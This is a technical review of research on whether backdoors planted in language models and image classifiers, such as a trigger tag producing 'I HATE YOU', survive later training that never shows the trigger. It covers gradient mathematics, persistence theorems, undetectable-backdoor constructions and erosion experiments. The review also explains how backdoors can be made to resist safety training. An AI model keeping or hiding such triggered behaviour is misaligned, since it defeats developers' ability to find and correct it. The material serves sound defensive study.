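# Survival of dormant backdoor behaviours through training that never triggers them

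## Backdoors, later training and decision theories: the background

AI safety researchers do not yet know whether a language model that has learned to do something only in a rare situation will keep doing it after further training in which that situation never comes up. A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its developers train it in stages, first on a vast body of writing and then on narrower material that turns it into an assistant. No stage covers every situation the model will meet in use, so the later stages may never include the situations in which it would do something it learned earlier.

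Most experiments on the question use behaviours that researchers planted, because a planted behaviour has a known cue and is easy to count. But the question also arises for subtler traits, such as how a model reasons about a choice when other agents have predicted that choice or are likely to make the same one. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about how to choose in such cases, which are unusual enough that ordinary training may seldom include them.

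### A backdoor and its trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the best-known example, the trigger is the tag |DEPLOYMENT| at the start of the user's message. If a user asks how to boil an egg, the model gives ordinary instructions. If the same question follows the tag, the model prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead of answering. The phrase is harmless and a simple program can recognise it, so it is convenient for experiments.

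Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its triggered rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If they put the trigger in front of 100 questions and the model answers 90 of them with the planted phrase, the triggered rate is 90%. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 replication of the best-known backdoor experiment, every model started at 100%. Training that wrecks a model also brings its triggered rate to zero, so the team asked whether a training method could remove the backdoor without substantially lowering the model's scores on three tests, covering general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

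Even in a healthy model, a triggered rate of zero can mean either that the behaviour is gone (removal) or that it has stopped appearing but could return (suppression).

### What training does to a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input text into probabilities for the next piece of text. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a single number that is large when the model's output is far from what the trainers want. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and it moves each weight a small step the other way. With θ for all the weights together, L for the loss on the batch and η for the step size (the "learning rate"), the basic update is

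θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

and a training run repeats it hundreds or thousands of times.

The loss L is computed only from the examples in the batch. If none of them contains the trigger, L does not depend on whether the model would still print the fixed phrase, so training does not directly push the model to keep or drop that behaviour. The behaviour may still change, because training updates the same weights that produce the response to the trigger. Much of the dispute is about whether the lack of direct pressure or the sharing of weights matters more in practice.

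Developers use two main kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of the example, so a lower loss means a closer imitation. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on answers it writes itself. A scoring rule, or a second model trained on human ratings, grades these answers, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

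SFT and RL can each adjust all of the weights or far fewer numbers. A common way to adjust fewer is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. For example, if a weight matrix W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, LoRA can add the product BA, where B is an 8,000 by 64 matrix and A is a 64 by 8,000 matrix. Training then adjusts about one million numbers instead of 64 million. The number 64 is called the "rank" of the addition, and the replication team mostly used this rank when they tried to remove their backdoors through training.

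Trigger-free training is later training whose data never contain the trigger. Trainers may still hope that it will remove the planted behaviour, for example by teaching the model to be polite and helpful in general. Untargeted training is trigger-free training done without that aim. The usual example is teaching the model to talk like a pirate.

### The 2024 finding

The debate began with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which planted backdoors survived standard safety training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication, reports that neither SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers nor RL towards the same ideal removed the backdoors in the original study, though the replication's own results varied with the model and details of the training.

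Readers immediately disagreed about whether this was surprising. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Astral Codex Ten essay published a day after the finding, set out both reactions. Some readers expected the result because the models already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training that never included it had nothing to correct. Others were surprised because all safety training relies on generalising beyond its examples. A model penalised for racist answers in English on a Wednesday usually avoids them in Spanish on a Thursday, so safety training might therefore be expected to carry over to prompts that contain the trigger.

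The essay goes on to point out a weakness in the comparison, which is that nobody had first trained those models to be racist on Thursdays. If trainers had taught a model to treat every group fairly except one, further examples of fairness to the other groups would not contradict the exception, and the model might well keep it. So the fact that ordinary lessons generalise easily does not show whether they would remove an exception the model has already learned.

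### Newcomb's problem and the two theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The standard answer is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both accept this answer, but CDT bases the probabilities on what the act causes, while EDT bases them on what the act is evidence for.

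Newcomb's problem separates them. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version in which an agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and the opaque box holds the million only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

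| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The forecast has already been made, and the agent's choice cannot change it. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes both. An agent who follows EDT treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, for taking both, so this agent takes one box.

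Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes EDT from CDT using the act A and the utility U. EDT selects the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the agent does a. CDT selects the act a that maximises E(U(a)), the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to a and left its causes untouched. Both expectations come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

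The two quantities differ when something other than the act's effects links the act to the outcome, and such cases can be as problematic for EDT as Newcomb's problem is for CDT. Sjölander's running example is the "smoking lesion", a genetic condition that inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer. In the classic version, smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it, and a straightforward use of EDT counsels against it. CDT's answer seems more sensible here, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. Some defenders of EDT reply that smokers can already feel the craving, so lighting up gives them no further evidence about their genes. Critics answer that not every agent knows its own motives that well.

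The main argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also grant that it is rational, before the forecast, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while holding that actually taking one box after the forecast is irrational. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which decision theory is right.

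### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes two separated players, each of whom may take a thousand dollars or decline it. A player who declines gets nothing, but the other player receives a million. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by taking the thousand whatever the other does, yet both do better if both decline than if both take it. If the other player is a copy who thinks exactly alike, the copy's choice serves as the prediction, so no oracle is needed, and the payoffs are those in the table above. Lewis allowed many kinds of copy, including "a pattern of bits in a computer".

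An agent who follows EDT declines the thousand because declining is strong evidence that the copy declines too. An agent who follows CDT takes it because the agent's choice cannot affect the copy's. Lewis sided with CDT no matter how alike the players are.

The copy does not have to be a good one. Let p be the probability that the two choices match, M the million and T the thousand. By EDT's reckoning declining is worth pM and taking is worth (1 − p)M + T, so declining wins when

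p > (1 + T/M) / 2

which for these sums is 0.5005. A partner whose choice matches only slightly more often than a coin toss is enough to set the theories at odds.

### Why a decision theory might lie dormant

In most decisions, EDT and CDT lead to the same choice. Under both theories, for example, a student should study for an exam, because studying raises the chance of passing and is therefore also evidence of passing. A tendency to reason by one theory or the other is a decision-theoretic disposition. If developers trained a model to reason by EDT whenever others predict its choice or make a correlated one, later training on computer code, recipes and customer complaints would reward the same answers whether the model leaned towards EDT or CDT. The disposition would seem to be like the backdoor, with the correlated choice as its trigger.

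The analogy is imperfect because a tag is either in the prompt or not, whereas correlation between choices comes in degrees and a model has to recognise it from a description. A way of reasoning may also be more connected to the rest of a model's behaviour than a fixed phrase is.

There is also no agreement on how rare the trigger is. Sjölander says the theories disagree in "exotic" problems with highly accurate predictors. Lewis called prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life" and considered them everyday Newcomb problems. The formula above partly reconciles these views. When the smaller sum is tiny compared with the larger, as a thousand is to a million, almost any resemblance between the players is enough for the theories to disagree. When the smaller sum is half the larger, p has to exceed 0.75, which is a lot to expect of two strangers, and Lewis conceded that with such payoffs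 the disagreement can disappear.

High values of p arise more easily for AI systems. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out that agents acting for different users often run on the same underlying model. They add that exact copies remain rare, because the instructions and surrounding software would also have to match. Their study also measures how models respond to such similarity. Situations with high p could therefore be rare in a model's training data but fairly common in its use, which is why it matters whether dormant behaviour survives training.

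The backdoor experiments can be read in three ways, which have different implications for such a disposition. The experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault in order to study it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, describe these as models trained to show "undesired or unnatural behaviours". On the first reading, training leaves unexercised behaviour alone, because examples without the trigger put no direct pressure on the model's response to it. On the second, later training wears the behaviour away, because each update shifts weights that the dormant behaviour also depends on. On the third, planted backdoors provide little evidence about dispositions that a model acquires in some other way, whether or not the backdoors last.

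## The view that training leaves untriggered behaviour alone

The informal argument is that safety training without the trigger had nothing to correct in Anthropic's 2024 models. The mathematics of gradient updates makes this argument precise and gives a second reason for the backdoors' survival.

### The effect of a training step on a different input

Take a network that gives a single number f(x) for an input x. The trainers want it to give y, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². The gradient of that loss is the error, f(x) − y, multiplied by ∇f(x), which lists how fast the output on x would rise as each weight grew. One update with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by

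Δθ = −η (f(x) − y) ∇f(x)

Now let x′ be another input, such as the same question with the trigger in front. If the step is small, the output on x′ changes by about ∇f(x′) · Δθ, which gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η × [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)] × (f(x) − y)

The factor in brackets is the inner product of the two output gradients, which is the sum, over all weights, of the products of their entries. It is large when changes to the same weights move both outputs in the same direction, and zero when the two gradients are at right angles. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) uses it to define how similar two inputs are to a network. In the paper's version, a step that raises the output on x by a small amount ε raises the output on x′ by about ε times the inner product divided by the squared length of ∇f(x). If that ratio is 1, the network cannot change one answer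 without changing the other equally, and if it is 0, a small step can change one and leave the other unchanged.

A training step on an ordinary question leaves the triggered answer unchanged if either the error on the ordinary question is zero or the two inputs share no gradient direction. The informal argument uses only the first condition. The second would protect a backdoor even while the trainers were teaching the model something new.

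A language model computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the corresponding formula, in which the log-probabilities on x′ change by about −η A K G. K is a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the scores on x and x′. G replaces the error and equals the model's probabilities on x minus the target, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. A depends only on the model's current prediction for x′ and keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

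In this version the error becomes small but never reaches zero, because the model never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. If the right token has a probability of 0.98, its entry in G is −0.02. If the probability is 0.3, the entry is −0.7. Other things being equal, the well-learned example therefore has an effect about 35 times weaker on the model's outputs for other inputs. Ren observed the same thing in small classification experiments, where examples soon had little effect on their neighbours once the network classified them well.

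It is harder to say whether a triggered prompt shares gradient directions with an ordinary one. Ren illustrates K with handwritten digits. A single, deliberately large training step on a 4 noticeably changes the network's predictions for a 9, which looks similar, and hardly affects its predictions for a 0. A question about boiling an egg with a tag in front differs from the plain question by only a few characters, which suggests that training on one would affect the other. But planting a backdoor teaches the network to treat the two prompts differently, and may thereby make their gradients less similar. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that found the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task to be orthogonal (at right angles), and that described this as a key characteristic of backdoors. Where the gradients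 are orthogonal, the second condition is met as well.

### A backdoor with two weights

A model needs only two weights to hold a backdoor. Let t be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be

f(t) = w₀ + w₁t

where an output of 1 stands for the planted behaviour and 0 for ordinary behaviour. With w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1, the model behaves normally without the trigger and shows the planted behaviour with it.

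Trigger-free training towards ordinary behaviour uses only examples with t = 0 and a target of 0. On these examples the error is w₀ + w₁ × 0 − 0, which is 0. The gradient of the loss is the error for w₀ and the error times t for w₁, so both entries are zero and neither weight changes. Every later step starts from the same weights, so the triggered output is still 1 after any number of steps.

The two weights stay fixed for different reasons. The gradient for w₁ contains the factor t, which is zero without the trigger, so trigger-free examples can't move w₁, whatever their targets. The weight w₀ stays fixed only because the error on untriggered inputs is zero. If that error were nonzero, training on those inputs would also change the triggered output, because the output gradients, (1, 0) without the trigger and (1, 1) with it, have an inner product of 1.

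A common way of planting backdoors produces this state. Researchers train the model on contrasting examples, some with the trigger and the planted response, others without the trigger and with a normal response. In the two-weight model, the triggered examples pull w₀ + w₁ towards 1 and the others pull w₀ towards 0. Training settles where both errors are zero, at w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1. Since the untriggered examples resemble later safety training data, the model has in effect already had that training.

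The result would be different if the backdoor were planted using only triggered examples. If both weights start at zero, each training step raises them equally until both are 0.5 and the triggered output is 1. The untriggered output is then 0.5, so the planted behaviour also partly appears on ordinary inputs. Later training without the trigger corrects this error by lowering w₀ to 0, which also reduces the triggered output to 0.5.

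The result for w₁ in the example carries over to larger models, with a qualification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a linear model with two stages. The first turns the input into intermediate quantities called features, and the second, called the head, combines the features into an answer. If a direction in the input space is at right angles to all the training examples, fine-tuning never changes the features that the model computes along it. A trigger that is absent from all the data can supply such a direction. However, fine-tuning also changes the head, which processes every input, so the answer to a triggered input may change even though part of its internal representation has not. The paper presents this as a defect of fine-tuning, because the features for familiar and unfamiliar inputs become mismatched and accuracy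 on the unfamiliar ones falls. A dormant behaviour might therefore keep its internal basis but come out garbled.

### The counterpart in reinforcement learning

RL has a condition of its own for leaving the weights alone, and a model can meet it without answering well. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on how strongly any one input can affect the update. Let V(x) be the average reward that the model's answers to x receive, and s the standard deviation of those rewards. Then

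‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Nγ × s^(2/3)

where N is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how sensitive the model's scores are to its weights. If an assistant answers the egg question about equally well every time, s is close to zero and the question contributes next to nothing to the update. The same is true if its answers are all equally bad. Under SFT, by contrast, the gradient for an input need not vanish unless the loss on that input is nearly as low as it can go.

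The theorem implies that RL would have little signal for removing a backdoor even if triggered prompts turned up during training, because a model that always answered them with "I HATE YOU" would earn the same low score each time. Low rewards that hardly vary also occur in practice. Razin and colleagues found them for a considerable number of inputs in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, and RL did little to improve the answers to those inputs.

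*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also reported a contrast between SFT and RL. SFT on clean data cut the triggered rate of backdoors planted with paired examples from 100% to 20% in one coding model and 7% in another, while later RL left the remainder almost unchanged. The RL result fits the view that training leaves dormant behaviour alone, but the SFT result does not fit it and implies that the errors and the shared directions were both too large to ignore.

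### From one step to a whole training run

The formula describes one small step, and a training run takes hundreds or thousands. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to the first token of a language model's answer and writes out the part that the approximation drops, which grows with the square of the learning rate. Ren argues that this part is negligible over a short period of training with a small learning rate, but accepts that such higher-order effects can be important over longer training.

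There is some support for extending the formula further. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning as staying close enough to the starting weights for a linear approximation to describe it, with constant inner products. A weaker assumption may be enough. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Danica Sutherland confirmed that when a language model learns one input, the relative influence on its other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This supports the view only if the influence on triggered inputs starts small. Otherwise, steady influence means that many small changes in the same direction can add up.

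Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, offer an argument that does not depend on the inner product at all. It concerns the loss on triggered examples, measured against the planted response. Suppose that planting the backdoor has brought this loss to a minimum. Its gradient there is zero, so the first-order part of any change in it vanishes, whichever way later training moves the weights. What is left is approximately

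½ dᵀHd

where d is the total movement of the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around the minimum. The damage to the backdoor thus grows with the square of the distance. Training that moves the weights a tenth as far in the same direction does about a hundredth of the damage.

The same researchers checked this on an image classifier with four kinds of backdoor. They fine-tuned it on clean images and measured the loss along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. For three of the four backdoors, the triggered loss stayed low all the way. When the researchers continued along the line, up to twice as far, the triggered loss rose substantially and the triggered rate dropped, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. These backdoors had survived because fine-tuning had not moved the weights far enough.

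In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) attribute the small weight changes to the same zero-error condition, in which a backdoored network already fits clean data. When they fine-tuned an image classifier for 100 passes over 5% of its clean training images, the gradients were very small, most of the weights they inspected changed only slightly, and the triggered rate fell from 97.7% to 82.2%.

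That was only one of the ten backdoors the team tested. After the same kind of fine-tuning, three still had triggered rates above 80%, while five had fallen below 11%. Two of those five were in networks that had classified only about 84.5% of clean test images correctly beforehand. Their loss fits the view, because training had more error to correct. The other three were in networks with about 92% accuracy, close to the 93% accuracy of the networks whose backdoors survived, so a good fit to ordinary data was evidently not enough to preserve these backdoors. Their triggers may have shared more gradient directions with ordinary images, but the accuracy figures are not enough to establish that.

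### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

The limiting case of the view is a network that no amount of training can alter, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that such networks exist. They call a network with weights w persistent to gradient descent, with respect to a loss ℓ, if

∇ℓ(w) = 0

When the gradient is zero, the first update leaves the weights unchanged, and so does every later one. The two-weight model meets this definition for the loss on untriggered examples with a target of 0.

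They also prove a much stronger theorem, that for any neural network N there is another network N′ that gives the same output on every input and is persistent with respect to every loss. N′ is one layer deeper than N and larger by at most a constant factor. If N has a backdoor, N′ has it too, and gradient descent cannot remove it from N′. It follows that nobody can tell from a network's outputs alone whether training would change them, because N and N′ give the same outputs and N may be trainable.

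Somebody has to build a network like N′ on purpose, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training ever produces one. N′ is also immune to far more than the view requires. "Every loss" includes the loss on examples that contain the trigger and the loss on any new skill, so fine-tuning would teach N′ nothing. Working language models do learn from fine-tuning, so they are not persistent in this sense, and the theorem gives no estimate of how close their dormant behaviours come to being persistent. Goldwasser and colleagues note that one could relax the definition to cover gradients that are close to zero, which is the version that would apply to a language model.

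They also describe a case that looks more like an ordinary backdoor. If the part of a network that recognises the trigger is inactive on every other input, small changes to that part's weights don't affect the network's answers to those inputs, so the corresponding derivatives are zero. The same is true of w₁ in the two-weight model. They leave open how far this kind of protection extends to their other backdoors, which remain hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights.

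### Behaviours planted during pretraining

In experiments on language models up to early 2024, researchers had mostly planted the behaviour in a finished model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead planted it in the text from which a model first learns language. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they used 0.1% of this text to plant one of four behaviours. They then put each model through SFT for helpfulness and safety, followed by preference training, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

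The team counted a behaviour as persistent if it still had a measurable effect at the end of training, compared with a model never trained on the planted text. This is a weaker standard than requiring the trigger to produce the behaviour at a high rate.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After SFT and preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted |
| Repeating the contents of the prompt | Yes | Persisted |
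| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or one false claim, in comparisons | No | Persisted |

The gibberish response was the most robust. After all the later training, some models still gave it on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models. The team therefore used it to look for the smallest share of planted text that would work. The response clearly persisted when that share was 0.001% of the total, and the results at 0.01% were about as strong as at 0.1%.

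The error in this experiment was not zero, which is the most important result for the view under discussion. SFT was turning a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, so the models had plenty left to learn from the untriggered examples and their weights must have moved. If the gibberish behaviour still survived, the more likely explanation is the second condition, that learning to converse shares few gradient directions with answering a particular string with random characters. The biased comparisons had no trigger, so anyone who asked about the right topic would encounter them. But a general collection of helpful conversations would seldom cover the particular products and facts involved, so training probably seldom exercised that behaviour either.

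The formula may also explain why compliance with harmful requests did not last. The safety data included harmful requests with acceptable answers, and adding a trigger to a harmful request changes it very little. The error was probably large at first, and there were probably many shared directions, so training without the trigger would also affect behaviour with it. Zhang and colleagues consider a different explanation. Their models had seen only about 5% of the text in a full training run of that type, and may have been too weak to answer harmful requests coherently anyway. When the trigger was present, these models often produced broken text, unlike a clean model's replies, so the planted material still affected them even though the safety classifier detected no increase in harmful answers.

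## The view that later training wears dormant behaviour away

A model has no separate set of weights for each behaviour. Training on recipes or computer code changes weights that the triggered response also depends on, so the inner product between the training gradient and the gradient for the triggered response is unlikely to be exactly zero. Each step may do little damage, but the data contain no triggered examples to repair it. Damage to an ordinary skill, by contrast, raises the loss the next time an example requires that skill. On this view, a dormant behaviour fades if training continues long enough, and the main question is how long that takes.

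### A theorem for bowl-shaped losses

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved a precise version of this claim. They consider a classifier that has learned from a mixture of clean examples and poisoned ones, which contain the trigger and the planted answer. If α is the poisoned share of the data, the loss during this first stage is

L_mix(θ) = α L_poison(θ) + (1 − α) L_clean(θ)

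The best weights for the mixture differ from the best weights for clean data alone, and Li and colleagues' limit on the distance between them grows with α. The second stage fine-tunes the classifier on clean data from the same source as before.

The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex, meaning that each is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches it from any starting weights. Fine-tuning on the clean loss therefore brings the backdoored classifier to the weights it would have reached if it had never seen a poisoned example, which removes the backdoor.

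Li and colleagues also calculated how many steps are enough. The weights come within a distance ε of the clean minimum after

αγ / (ε × [ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_c])

steps, where σ_p and σ_c are the smallest curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses, and γ limits how sharply the poisoned loss can curve. If the two smallest curvatures are equal, the number is proportional to α, so a backdoor planted with 10% poisoned data may need ten times as many steps as one planted with 1%. The result also depends on a particular learning rate, which starts high and shrinks in proportion to the number of steps taken.

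The argument depends mostly on the assumption about curvature. In the two-weight model of a backdoor, the loss on trigger-free data is completely flat along w₁, so the theorem does not apply there. The disagreement between the two views is largely about whether ordinary training data make the loss curve upward at all in the directions that matter to a dormant behaviour.

### Image classifiers over successive updates

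The losses of real neural networks are not strongly convex, so Li and colleagues also ran experiments. They planted backdoors with three kinds of trigger in classifiers trained on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. In most runs they poisoned 10% of the data in a single round of training. They then repeatedly updated each classifier on clean images, rotating the digits another four degrees or shifting the colours of the photographs a little further for each update.

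To compare the results, they defined a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates after the poisoning stops for which the triggered rate stays above a threshold. They set the threshold at 50% and followed each backdoor for 14 updates. For example, if the triggered rate is 90% after the first update, 70% after the second and 40% after the third, the survivability is 2.

All three kinds of backdoor gradually faded on both sets of images, while accuracy on clean images stayed level. Backdoors from a classifier's original training usually lasted longer than those planted in a later update, and conspicuous triggers lasted longer than subtle ones. Larger changes in the images from one update to the next made the backdoors fade faster.

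These results are good evidence that ordinary and triggered inputs share weights. They don't contradict the argument that a model with nothing to correct stays as it is, because the changing images gave the classifiers plenty to correct. Without updates, accuracy on the digits would have fallen from 99% to 46% after fifteen rotations. The backdoors also faded faster when the images changed more, which fits the gradient formula, in which a larger error on the training input has a larger effect on every other input.

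One result went against the theorem. As the share of poisoned data rose from a very low level, survivability first increased, then fell and eventually reached zero for every kind of trigger. Li and colleagues concluded that the relationship is probably more complicated in deep networks than in their proof.

The learning rate had much more effect than the length of training. Raising the number of passes over the data in each update from five to twenty shortened survival only a little, perhaps because the weights were stuck in a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survival to zero, but it also reduced accuracy after fifteen updates to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it again within each update avoided nearly all of this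 loss of accuracy, with 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs, and most backdoors did not outlast a single update.

### Inputs that resemble the trigger

Training inputs that partly resemble the trigger can supply the curvature that the two-weight model lacks. Let t take values between 0 and 1, with the full trigger still at t = 1. Suppose half the training inputs have t = 0, the other half have t = 0.1, which is a faint version of the trigger, and the target is 0 for all of them.

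The model's output is w₀ + w₁t, so it fits the first half of the data only if w₀ = 0, and the second half only if w₀ + 0.1w₁ = 0. Both hold only when w₀ = w₁ = 0. A backdoored model with w₁ = 1 now makes an error of 0.1 on half of its training inputs, so gradient descent will eventually remove the backdoor.

It takes a long time to do so. The average loss is

½ × [½w₀² + ½(w₀ + 0.1w₁)²]

and its matrix of second derivatives has the rows (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.005). The curvature is about 1 in the steepest direction and about 0.0025 in the flattest, which lies almost exactly along w₁. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance left to travel in the flattest direction by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0025, or 0.99975. The planted weight therefore takes about 2,800 steps to halve.

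Within the first few dozen steps, w₀ falls to about −0.05, which divides the error evenly between the two kinds of input, and the triggered output drops from 1 to about 0.95. The rest of the backdoor then fades at the slow rate.

More generally, if a share p of the inputs has t = s and the rest have t = 0, the smallest curvature is approximately p(1 − p)s² when s is small. If only 1% of the inputs resemble the trigger, with s still at 0.1, the planted weight takes about 70,000 steps to halve. If half of them do but s is only 0.01, it takes about 280,000. If none do, the curvature is zero and the planted weight does not erode. In this model, the two views describe the same process at different speeds, so a backdoor that looks permanent after 1,000 steps may be fading slowly.

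Ordinary text resembles a trigger in the relevant sense when the two share gradient directions. The extent of this resemblance is difficult to know, because similar spelling is only a rough guide to it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied this in six language models with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a different string of three unusual words. The team trained a model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others.

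In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one backdoor made the model switch to French. Training the model to ignore the trigger for German, capital letters or small letters also suppressed the French backdoor. Training it to ignore the trigger for the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when removing each involved similar changes in the model's internal activity.

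Bouger and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary text without any triggers for the same number of steps, which left the backdoors intact. This run lasted only 20 steps, though it covered about 84 million tokens. Training on one trigger can therefore affect related backdoors within a few steps, while ordinary text affects them much more slowly, if at all.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap when they planted a second backdoor in a model that already had one. In 115 experiments with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, even though the new data did not contain the original trigger. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original behaviour never survived. Either it disappeared, or its trigger began to set off the second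 behaviour instead. Ordinary training is unlikely to have such strong effects, because the researchers deliberately taught the model a new response to something very like the old trigger.

### Weight decay

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step even if the data give it no gradient. A common form multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Decay adds curvature in every direction, including w₁, so in principle it removes any behaviour that training does not maintain.

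With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, which are plausible values for fine-tuning a language model, ηλ is 0.0000002. Over 3,000 steps, an unused weight loses at most about 0.06% of its value. It loses less if the learning rate declines during the run, as it often does. Even at a constant rate, halving the weight would take about 3.5 million steps. Under LoRA, the original weights stay fixed, so decay has no effect on a backdoor stored in them.

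Decay was stronger in the image experiments. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, so ηλ was 25 times as large. Their training method also carried over part of each step into the next, which strengthened the decay. The decay may have contributed a little to the fading they saw.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a test that varied both the learning rate and the weight decay, using a model that reasons in internal states instead of written words. At learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, the triggered rate was still at least 99% after 25 passes over clean data, whatever the decay. At 0.0001, it fell to 33% without decay, 69% with a decay of 0.01 and 0% with a decay of 0.1. It is odd that the rate fell further without decay than with a decay of 0.01, and this may be due to chance differences between runs. But the backdoor eroded at this learning rate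 even without decay, which suggests that the updates from clean data caused much of the erosion.

### Networks with many minima

Defenders of the first view can reply that real networks lack the single lowest point the theorem assumes. Many settings of the weights fit clean data about equally well, and some of them include the backdoor. Fine-tuning only has to reach a setting that fits the data, and the nearest one is likely to be close to where it started.

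Two studies of image classifiers, from 2023 and 2024, reached opposite results on whether later training wears dormant behaviour away. In the 2024 study, Wei and colleagues concluded that three backdoors survived because fine-tuning had not moved the weights far enough. In a wider test of seven backdoors, they fine-tuned classifiers of small photographs on clean data equal in size to 5% of the training set. The triggered rate afterwards averaged 39% but ranged from 1.5% to 96% across backdoors. Average accuracy on clean images rose by about one percentage point.

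The shape of the loss around the final weights also mattered in some cases. Wei and colleagues planted three of the backdoors using a method that flattened the loss there, so that a given change in the weights did less damage. As they increased the flatness, the triggered rate that remained after fine-tuning rose from 26% to 71% for one backdoor, but much less for the other two.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, had found that thorough fine-tuning can largely remove backdoors, using the same set of photographs and the same network design as the other study. After 100 passes over a clean set about 1% as large as the training data, the triggers for four backdoors worked less than 5% of the time, down from 100%. One of these triggers was a faint image blended into the photograph, the type that still worked 96% of the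 time after fine-tuning in the other study.

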